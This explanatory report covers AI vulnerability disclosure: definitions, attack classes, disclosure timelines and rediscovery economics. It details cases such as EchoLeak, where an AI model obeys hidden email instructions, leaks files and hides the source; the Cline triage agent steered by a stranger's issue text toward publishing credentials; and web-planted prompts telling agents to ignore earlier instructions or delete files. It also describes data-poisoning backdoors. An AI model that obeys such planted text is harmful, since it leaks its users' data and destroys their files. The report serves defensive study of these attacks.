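# Finding and disclosing AI vulnerabilities before attackers use them

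## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system?

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system violate its security or safety policy. AI systems have vulnerabilities, as all software does. For example, an assistant with access to a company's files might send them to a stranger, or a chatbot might give out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. Developers, independent researchers and criminals all look for such weaknesses. Whoever finds one must decide whom to tell and when, and people in computer security have argued about that decision since long before chatbots existed.

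Much of the vocabulary for disclosing AI vulnerabilities comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between finders and makers since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". For a mail server, the implicit policy is mostly clear. Nobody has to write down that strangers may not read a user's email. But a chatbot can say almost anything, so people often disagree about what its policy forbids, and therefore about whether a given bad behaviour is a vulnerability.

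### The terms, applied to one assistant

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads its user's email and files. In the attack Fortune (2025) outlines, an outsider sends an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email while scanning the mailbox in the background and follows the instructions without the user clicking on anything. It pulls sensitive data out of internal files, then conceals where the instructions came from. Aim reported the weakness to Microsoft's security response centre.

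The broadest term for what Aim found is "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI systems, defines flaws as any conditions or behaviours that let a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone means harm. If Copilot misreads a harmless email and tells its user that a meeting has moved to Friday, that is only a flaw. The flaw Aim found, that Copilot follows instructions in a stranger's email, is also a vulnerability because an attacker can exploit it.

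Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They say safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. In practice, the meanings differ slightly. For example, an assistant that can open every internal document and also reads mail from any sender is a hazard as soon as a company deploys it, even before anyone has worked out a way to abuse it.

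An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability, and exploitation is its use against a real target. A researcher who demonstrates the leak on a test account has an exploit but has not attacked a real target. A criminal who sends the email to a bank is attempting exploitation. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred, so the bank has an incident if its data get out. CERT/CC also counts attempted violations, so an email that Copilot processed without leaking any data could be an incident under its definition but not under theirs. Anyone comparing two counts of AI incidents should check which definition each one uses.

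The attack on the bank involves a zero-day if Microsoft did not know of the vulnerability, or had no fix for it, when the email arrived. People use the term inconsistently. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings each for zero-day vulnerability, zero-day exploit and zero-day attack. Under one of these nine meanings, the maker may know about the vulnerability and even have a fix, as long as the public does not know about the vulnerability.

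### The main classes

An AI system is a trained model with ordinary software around it, and an attacker can target the model, the software or the data the model learned from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a glossary for attacks specific to AI.

AI systems can also have ordinary software bugs, which are easy to forget. A chat service has a login page, a database and connections to other programs, and each can fail as it would on any website. A database exposed to the internet reveals users' conversations even if the model works as intended.

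Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. The model can therefore treat a stranger's text as an instruction from the user or the application's designer. In the indirect form, the attacker targets the user without interacting with the assistant, by planting text in a web page, a document or, as with Copilot, an email that the assistant will read.

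A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. The user is the attacker, and any harm falls on third parties whom the output helps someone to hurt.

In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data that a developer trains a model on. The result may be a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, then does what the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal use to avoid raising suspicion. This rarity also means that ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Defenders can't learn of the vulnerability before the attacker does, because the attacker put it there.

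Attackers can steal a model or its training data. Model extraction recovers details of the model's architecture or parameters, while training data extraction uses particular inputs to make the model output parts of its training data. Fixing the vulnerability prevents further theft but can't undo earlier theft.

Companies disagree about how much of this counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's AI bounty rules exclude attempts to make a model reveal its operator's standing instructions, and also prompt injection that affects only the attacker. Complaints about harmful content go through a separate category. Google, according to Longpre and colleagues, defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a sharper disagreement. Tenable, a security company, first contacted GitHub about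 a prompt injection in a programming assistant in July 2025 and submitted the finding to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, four weeks later. The vendor held that an existing feature for marking projects as trusted should deal with the problem, so it was not a security issue. Two parties can agree on everything an assistant did and still disagree about whether it reveals a vulnerability, because they have different policies in mind.

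There is also no common catalogue to settle what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Ordinary software has the CVE system, which gives each known vulnerability in a product a public identifier. AI has no widely accepted standard for classifying its weaknesses, as *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) adds that the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems complicates reporting and repair.

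### The life of a vulnerability

Someone introduces a vulnerability, usually by mistake, while writing code, choosing a design or gathering training data. Whoever finds it, perhaps years later, may report it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor develops a fix, and the people who run the product install it. The vulnerability is also made public, and attackers may exploit it.

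Few constraints keep events in that order. A vendor cannot fix a vulnerability it does not know about, and nobody can install a fix that does not exist, but an attack can come at any point after discovery. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* assumes discovery and follows six later events: the vendor knows, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public knows, a working exploit is public, and attacks occur. These can happen in 70 orders. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks the orders by twelve preferences about which event should come before which. For instance, it is better for the vendor to know before attacks begin, and for a fix to be in place before the public knows. Five of the 70 orders show how much the sequence matters.

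| Order of events | Who is open to attack | Preferences met, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor knows, fix ready, fix in place, public knows, exploit public, attacks | Almost nobody | 12 |
| Vendor knows, fix ready, public knows, exploit public, attacks, fix in place | Users who have not yet installed the fix | 9 |
| Public knows, vendor knows, exploit public, attacks, fix ready, fix in place | Every user, with a warning but no fix | 5 |
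| Vendor knows, attacks, exploit public, public knows, fix ready, fix in place | Every user, without a warning, although the vendor could have given one | 3 |
| Attacks, exploit public, public knows, vendor knows, fix ready, fix in place | Every user, and at first only the attackers know | 0 |

If every event that could come next were equally likely at each step, the best history would have a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 384. The worst would have a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 12, because in the model everything after a public exploit follows automatically. On the same assumption, CERT/CC calculates that the vendor learns of a vulnerability before attacks in three histories out of four, but that a fix is in place before publication in fewer than one in 25. Real events are not equally likely, but the figures are a useful baseline. A vendor that hears of its vulnerabilities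 before the attacks three times in four has done no better than chance.

It also matters who installs the fix. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix a vulnerability without telling anyone, so the public may never hear about it. Customers who run software themselves need an announcement so that they know to update, but attackers read it too. Vulnerabilities in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to fix because the developer cannot recall the copies. CERT/CC uses the term "forever day" for a vulnerability that will probably never get a fix, such as one in an abandoned product or in a system whose owner never updates it. Vulnerabilities in old copies of an open-weight model arguably qualify.

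In ordinary software, the fix usually comes before publication. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the vendor released a fix and then disclosed the vulnerability in 242 cases (78% of its sample), waiting 17 days on average between the two. The vendor therefore knows about the flaw for some time before the public does. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls this period the disclosure gap and measures it from the day someone reserves a CVE identifier to the day the entry appears. Since a vendor reserves an identifier only after accepting a report or confirming a flaw, the full time from discovery to disclosure is at least that long.

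The start of exploitation is much harder to date. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them, a fix for 15.7%, and the report to the vendor for none. Most of their exploitation dates were only the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability. So for the great majority of these cases, an outsider cannot tell from such records which row of the table applies.

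### Who looks, and who learns the result

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes several ways to handle a known vulnerability and the reasons people give for each. Under no disclosure, the finder or the vendor keeps everything private, sometimes by contract. They hope that attackers will never find the weakness themselves, and vendors also want to avoid bad press. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, without waiting for a fix, so attackers get them too, and the vendor may learn of the problem at the same time as everybody else. Its defenders say that users can then protect themselves and demand action, and that other researchers can check the finding.

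Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports privately, the vendor gets some time to produce a fix (the disclosure window), and publication follows the fix or a deadline. CERT/CC avoids the older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors and finders each tend to think the other side is irresponsible. AI researchers can end up practising full disclosure without choosing it, by uploading a paper on a new jailbreak before writing to the developer. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) observes that putting a paper on language model security in an open-access archive is itself a form of public disclosure.

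Red teaming and bug bounties are two organised ways to find vulnerabilities. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to see what breaks. The testers may be the developer's own staff or invited outsiders, and the developer decides what they can access, which can include versions of a model that the public never gets. The results go to the developer, who decides how much to publish. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid report. Bounty hunters generally have the same access as any customer. The developer learns the result first, and the programme's terms determine whether anyone else learns it.

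In an audit, by contrast, an outside party judges whether a developer's claims are true by checking them against evidence, some of it not public, such as internal test records. An audit can succeed without finding a new vulnerability. The auditor reports to the developer and, depending on the arrangement, to a regulator or the public. Most audits can go only as far as the developer's cooperation allows. A researcher who opens an account and starts probing has no agreement that the developer will cooperate, and may also lack a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans.

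### Before an incident or after it

Under a reactive regime, people investigate an incident after it happens, repair the damage and perhaps punish someone, while under a proactive regime they look for weaknesses beforehand. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that the rules that reach software vendors are reactive because they take effect when a third party observes exploitation, regardless of what the vendor knows internally. Most real arrangements mix the two. A vendor may learn of a vulnerability from its own testers, a researcher or an attack, and a good investigation of one company's incident can help another company avoid a similar one.

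The case for letting outsiders probe AI systems rests partly on the claim that, if no outsider looks, flaws stay hidden until somebody attacks. This could be wrong, because the developer's own staff or a user may find the flaw first. It is also possible that nobody, attackers included, would ever have found it, in which case the outsider's search has created dangerous knowledge. The claim is hard to test because, as CERT/CC remarks, vulnerabilities that people keep quiet about are by definition hidden from public view. There is some evidence from ordinary software. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers were using before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. The study shows how long a vulnerability can stay secret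 while in use, but it cannot show how many vulnerabilities attackers missed, because its sample includes only those they found.

The other claim is that looking for vulnerabilities before an attack works better than reacting to one. The harm a search prevents, weighed against the resources it takes and the risk that its findings help attackers, is a better test of this claim than the number of vulnerabilities found. That risk is real, because Bilge and Dumitraş also saw the volume of attacks rise by up to five orders of magnitude once the vulnerabilities they studied became public. Sistany argues that automated tools have made vulnerabilities so easy to find that organisations now find more than they can repair. A search that mostly adds to the list of known, unfixed vulnerabilities may leave users no safer, and the list would help any attacker who stole it.

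## Who finds AI vulnerabilities first, researchers or attackers?

If AI vulnerabilities stay hidden until somebody attacks, vendors should mostly learn of them from the damage. A clean test would let outsiders examine half of a set of similar AI systems, then compare the attacks on the two halves. The available evidence is cruder, consisting of a few cases with reliable dates and surveys of the web for attempted attacks. The cases can be sorted by who found the weakness first and whether the vendor acted before anyone exploited it.

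| Case | Who found the weakness first | Had the vendor heard of it before the exploitation? | Did the vendor act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Researchers | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| ShadowRay, in the Ray framework, 2023–2025 | Researchers, probably | Yes, probably | No, it disputed the report |
| Cline, a programming assistant, 2026 | A researcher, probably | Yes | No, it waited until publication and then missed one credential |
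| Binance's internal AI tool, 2026 | Attackers, apparently | Apparently not | No |

These cases are well documented partly because they were dramatic, so they can't show how common each outcome is.

### Four cases by their dates

Aim reported a Copilot vulnerability, which it named EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May and Aim published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. If Microsoft is right that no customers were affected before the fix, this is close to the best of CERT/CC's 70 histories. Outsiders cannot check, because the records that would reveal an earlier theft belong to Microsoft and its customers. Anyone else who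 found the vulnerability during the roughly four months Microsoft spent fixing it could also have used it.

How hidden EchoLeak was is also debatable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In each, a stranger's instructions get into an assistant that can read private data and has some way to send data out. Aim may have been alone in knowing about the new path it found to this kind of failure, but anyone at Microsoft or elsewhere who had read about the other products had good reason to look for one.

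In the ShadowRay case, the vendor knew about the weakness and decided it wasn't a vulnerability. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many machines. In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, found by the security company Bishop Fox, was that Ray does not check who is giving it work, so anyone who can reach its control panel can use the machines. According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Anyscale's reasons were that Ray is meant to run other people's code, so users must keep it off open networks, and that a built-in check might give them false confidence.

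That position is reasonable for a framework that only experts run on closed networks, but many users did not run Ray that way. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised as a result of Shadow Vulnerability* described attackers who were mining cryptocurrency on other people's Ray machines and could also read passwords and company data there. Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, also said that some of Ray's own deployment instructions encouraged users to expose the control panel. The dispute made things worse because many scanning tools skip any CVE tagged "disputed", so companies that regularly checked their systems got no warning.

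Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported malicious activity, and a day after Oligo's publication it released a tool that lets users check whether their machines are exposed. The attacks continued, and in November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that new groups were exploiting the same weakness, perhaps since September 2024. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand, although some were decoys and they had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable. Ray has since added an optional login check in version 2.52.0, but MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the official record of the vulnerability, is still tagged "disputed".

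Attackers may even have found the ShadowRay vulnerability before researchers did. Oligo dated the earliest mining software it saw to 21 February 2024, three months after the disclosure. But an internet address involved in the attack had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, before the disclosure. Oligo took this as a sign that the break-in might have started then, and its claim of seven months of exploitation depends on that date. An open port is weak evidence of an attack, since the owner could have left it open for months before anyone noticed. Oligo itself told TechTarget that it did not consider ShadowRay a zero-day.

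The maintainers of Cline, an open-source programming assistant, also received a warning but did not respond to it. On 21 December 2025 they set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so a stranger's text could steer it towards the credentials used to publish Cline. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January 2026, eleven days after it arose, as he describes in *Clinejection* (2026).

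Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that nobody addressed the report until Khan published on 9 February, 39 days after submitting it. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, so a difficult repair cannot explain the delay. Perhaps no one had read the report. Cline afterwards promised, among other changes, to actively monitor its security mailbox and GitHub's reporting channel, which Khan had used. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes an earlier warning to Cline about a different prompt injection, which the security company reported on 27 August 2025 and published 83 days later.

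On 9 February Cline also began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential for one distribution channel. The mistake went unnoticed because Cline's management page showed no active credentials. On 17 February somebody used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours and installed a second, harmless program on users' computers. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026) thought the evidence fitted a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. It was an incident either way, because real users got software that neither they nor Cline had chosen.

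Nobody has publicly established when the intruder took the credential. The vulnerable agent was gone half an hour after Khan's post appeared, so the intruder had probably got in by then. Superagent (2026), a security vendor's blog, reports that someone appears to have tried the attack before the post. Cline lends this some support by thanking Khan, in its own account, for spotting signs of compromise in its nightly release process. If the theft came before the post, Khan interrupted an attack that Cline had not noticed, but if it came afterwards, the post may have shown the intruder how to get in.

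The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the only one of the four where attackers seem to have clearly been first. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the dates from the company's investigation. In June 2026 an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they tricked a second engineer with a fake job interview and took over that engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two more engineers' machines. On 29 October they stole about $6.3 billion.

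Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the theft (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." The tool therefore deserves only part of the blame. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, which suggests that the tool had more access than it should have, but the published accounts do not explain the weakness or mention any earlier warning about it.

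An outside researcher could hardly have given such a warning. Copilot is on sale and the code of Ray and Cline is public, but outsiders can't examine a company's internal tool unless the company invites them. The lack of an earlier report is consistent with outsiders having had no chance to look, and also with Binance's staff having known about the weakness and never mentioned it in public.

### Attempts on the open web

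Outsiders can count prompt injection attempts, which is unusual for an AI attack, because others can find instructions planted on a public web page. Two companies published such counts in 2026.

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it belonged on the page. People reviewed the results.

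Much of what remained was harmless or self-serving. Some page authors jokingly asked visiting AI agents to change their tone, some asked them to add context to summaries, and some businesses asked to be recommended over competitors. A small number of pages were designed to steal data, and others contained commands for the agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and that the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

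Google ran the same scan on several snapshots, and its malicious detections rose by 32% from November 2025 to February 2026. At that pace the number would roughly triple in a year, but three months is a short period. Google did not publish the underlying count, or what share of pages or injections was malicious, so the 32% could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classifies prompt injections by their aim. It draws on telemetry, the data that security systems collect as they run. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Data destruction followed at 14.2%, and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 rates the last two as critical and high in severity, respectively, so at least 23.7% of the aims it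 recorded were seriously malicious. These figures are shares of the injections Unit 42 detected, so they don't measure how much of the web is dangerous.

The severity ratings also need care because they reflect the harm each injection would do if it worked. Unit 42 had little visibility into which ones succeeded. A page with one hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if it is unlikely to work. The methods were mostly simple. In 37.8% of cases the author had not hidden the text, and 85.2% relied on persuasion, such as posing as an administrator. The most elaborate example, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement with 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad-checking system.

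Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that attackers are actively weaponising prompt injection, while Google describes them as experimenting. The evidence fits Google's description better. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint, which also saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

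In 2025 researchers had published working methods for stealing data through prompt injection, but Google found no significant use of them on the pages it scanned. On the open web, at least, attackers were behind the researchers. Google expects this to change, because AI agents can now do more on their users' behalf and attackers can automate more of their own work.

Both studies could have missed the best attacks. Google's first step selects pages with well-known phrases, so it favours crude injections and might miss more original ones. The archive also leaves out most social media. Neither study covers private email, which EchoLeak used and which a careful attacker seeking company data would have more reason to use.

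### What never enters the record

The known cases can also overstate how often researchers are first, because researchers who find a vulnerability usually want credit and publish, while attackers want to keep it secret. Suppose researchers are first to find 100 vulnerabilities and publish 80 of them, while attackers are first to find 200, of which 20 become public. Researchers would then be first in 80% of the 100 public cases, even though attackers were first twice as often overall. These figures are invented, but no one knows the true ones, and very different publication rates for the two groups could produce the same public record.

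The attacks that become known tend to be hard to hide. Mining software keeps a processor busy, and owners notice the loss of $6.3 billion. An assistant that sends one document to a stranger may leave no sign that its user would see. Vendors also differ in how well they can rule out past attacks. Cline compared its published releases with its source code and found no unauthorised version other than the one from 17 February, which is fairly strong evidence that there were no others. Few vendors can check as thoroughly whether anyone has ever got their assistant to leak data.

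The record also omits most of the vulnerabilities that vendors find themselves, because vendors can fix their own servers without disclosing anything. It therefore probably understates how often vendors find vulnerabilities before both researchers and attackers. No count includes the vulnerabilities that nobody has found. Some of these will eventually cause an incident, while others will disappear when the vendor retires the product.

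### Unknown, or known and left alone

Researchers sometimes find AI vulnerabilities before attackers use them. They reported EchoLeak, the Ray weakness and the Cline weakness to the vendors before any confirmed attack, and they described ways to steal data through prompt injection well before attackers used them widely on the web.

The more careful version applies only where no outsider looks, and the cases support it only weakly. For EchoLeak and Cline, nothing public suggests that the vendor's own staff found the problem before an outsider reported it. Binance's tool, which outsiders could not examine, came to public attention through a theft. But vendors seldom announce what their own staff find, so the public record would look the same if staff had often found problems first. Two or three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

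The cases better support the view that hidden vulnerabilities are only part of the problem. In two of the three cases that ended in exploitation, the vendor had received a report well before the known harm. Anyscale read the report it received and disagreed with it. Cline left its report unanswered, then fixed the weakness quickly but made a mistake with one credential. Both weaknesses were effectively known, although most people running Ray did not know they were exposed.

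The right response depends on whether defenders already know of the weakness. If none of them do, someone has to search for it, and in a case like Binance's that person would need access to internal tools. If the vendor knows and has not acted, another search adds little. A second researcher who examined Ray in 2024 would have found what Bishop Fox had already reported. Ray's users needed a vendor that accepted the report, or at least a warning that their scanners would show them.

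## Does finding a flaw first keep it from attackers?

Finding a vulnerability before attackers do protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. The attacker might never have found it, or might have many others to choose from. To protect users, a search therefore has to find the vulnerabilities that attackers were going to find, or remove so many that attackers have trouble finding any. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that searches did either, and researchers have argued about the data ever since.

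### The case against looking

Rescorla compares two cases of a vulnerability in widely used software. In the first, a researcher finds it and tells the vendor, which publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the vulnerability from the publication and break into the machines of users who have not installed the fix, causing an amount of damage A. In the second, an attacker finds the vulnerability first and exploits it in secret until somebody notices, causing damage S. The vendor then publishes a fix and break-ins follow as before, so the total damage is S + A.

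A researcher who reports a vulnerability therefore brings about the cost A. A researcher who keeps quiet brings about no cost unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which has some probability p. Reporting is better only if

p × (S + A) > A

For reporting to reduce damage, p, the chance of rediscovery, must be above 50% if secret exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, and above 80% if it does a quarter as much. Rescorla thought secret exploitation usually did less damage, because fewer attackers know about the vulnerability and heavy use exposes it. The inequality also overstates the case for reporting, since it treats everyone who might rediscover the vulnerability as an attacker.

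To estimate p, the chance that someone rediscovers a given vulnerability, Rescorla assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order. Then p is at most the share of all vulnerabilities that anyone ever finds. If people eventually find 80 of a product's 100 vulnerabilities, p could be as high as 80%, but if they find 80 of 10,000, p is below 1%. Nobody can count the vulnerabilities that remain, but if searchers are using up a limited supply, new finds should become rarer as a product ages. Rescorla looked for that decline in a public vulnerability database as it stood in May 2003.

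Rescorla found little sign that finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply. The rate of discovery showed no clear downward trend in any of the four operating systems he examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, only one of four years, 1999, showed a significant decline. When he pooled all the data, the supply halved roughly every three years (2.5 years in one part of the paper and 3.5 in another). But pooling exaggerates the decline, because a program released two years ago can't yet have any five-year-old vulnerabilities.

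Rescorla found reporting hard to justify even if the supply of vulnerabilities is slowly depleted. If attackers will eventually find every vulnerability, a researcher who keeps quiet still postpones the harm, and economists usually count later harm as smaller. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it would have to do 52% more harm, and Rescorla thought even a 10% difference was unlikely.

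Rescorla limited this argument to routine reports of known types of vulnerability, so it doesn't rule out the value of research into new types. The argument also assumes that fixing a vulnerability means publishing it. A vendor that can fix one without publishing it avoids most of A, which makes the inequality much easier to satisfy.

The assumption that bugs are found in random order is harder to defend. When Rescorla summarised the paper on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that long experience suggested that when one person finds a bug, others are likely to find it too. Rescorla answered that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

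### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Rescorla's database poorly recorded which old versions of a program each vulnerability affected, so it was hard to tell when the vulnerability had entered the code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by working through the complete change history of the OpenBSD operating system. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and concentrated on the 87 that were already in the code at the start of that period. No one could add to that group, so any depletion should show up there.

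Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how software failures become rarer, one of which fitted the data acceptably. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period, which would leave about 42 in the code. The expected wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42 days.

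So vulnerabilities can run out, at least in OpenBSD, but slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people reported during the study had taken more than two and a half years to find, even though OpenBSD's developers were unusually devoted to security. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly for that devotion, reasoning that if it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. But the improvement they found in OpenBSD is only weak evidence that a product whose developers have other priorities would improve too.

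They also had no measure of how hard people were looking. Reports would also have halved if half of the searchers had lost interest. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found support for this concern in Mozilla's software, where the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Counting reports can't establish whether more fixes attracted more people or more people produced more fixes.

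*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Together with the earlier study, these results make Rescorla's strongest possibility, that flaws are not depleted at all, unlikely for mature software that people search hard for flaws and change slowly. They do not show that depletion is fast enough to leave attackers without usable flaws within a product's life.

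### How often two people find the same vulnerability

A search can also protect users without exhausting anything, if attackers would have found the same vulnerabilities. Suppose other people rediscover a share r of known vulnerabilities each year, and that this rate stays constant. The chance that somebody rediscovers a given one within T years is

p = 1 − (1 − r)^T

because it has to escape notice in every year, with a chance of 1 − r each time. For a period of 90 days, T is 90/365. The table applies the formula to a published estimate of 5.7% a year and to an invented rate of 50%.

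| Yearly rate | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% | 50% | 97% |

Ninety days is a common disclosure window. If vendors take the full 90 days to fix each of 1,000 reported vulnerabilities, other people will find about 14 of them in the meantime at the lower rate of 5.7% a year, and about 157 at the higher rate of 50%. Shortening the window to 30 days reduces these numbers to about 5 and 55. How much a 90-day window helps attackers therefore depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth.

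The formula also shows how long it takes before Rescorla's inequality favors reporting. If secret and public exploitation do equal damage, p must pass 50%, which takes almost 12 years at an annual rate of 5.7% and one year at 50%. If automatic updates reduce the damage after publication to a ninth of the damage from secret exploitation, the threshold drops to 10%, and a vulnerability passes it in less than two years even at 5.7%. Rescorla's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how quickly users install fixes, and he recommended more automatic patching in the same paper.

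The 5.7% figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the research institute RAND. The data cover 207 vulnerabilities, with exploits for them, from a private research group whose records run from 2002 to 2016, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017). RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a nation-state. The group's vulnerabilities and exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

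*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%, among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In the paper's first version, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher because it counted some duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and some repeat reports by the same person. The revised version counts a rediscovery only if the two finders were different.

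Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. RAND measured how often a secret vulnerability became public in a given year, so it would have missed cases where a second group found the same vulnerability and also kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often two parties reported the same vulnerability to the vendor, using records that span several years for some products. Their 12.7% is therefore not a yearly rate, and it would be a mistake to use it as r in the formula.

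The vulnerabilities also differ. A group that builds exploits for its own use has reason to prefer vulnerabilities that others are unlikely to find. Chrome and Firefox attract large numbers of researchers, many seeking the same bounties. An attacker looking for a way into Chrome searches the same code as these researchers, so the higher figure may be the better guide for popular products.

Rediscovery also seems to come early. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. If that holds for Chrome alone, a second party found at least 6.5% of its vulnerabilities within a month, more than ten times what the formula gives at 5.7% a year. Assuming a constant rate therefore understates the danger in the first weeks. One likely reason is that people tend to look in the same place at the same time, perhaps because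 a new technique has made one kind of vulnerability easy to find. The OpenSSL vulnerability Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

Neither study measured the relevant probability, which is how often attackers find what researchers have found. Herr, Schneier and Morris give limited evidence on the reverse case, in which defenders find what attackers already have. A leaked set of hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency included five serious vulnerabilities. Somebody had already detected one of the five in use, and the vendor had fixed it. That would be a rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five were.

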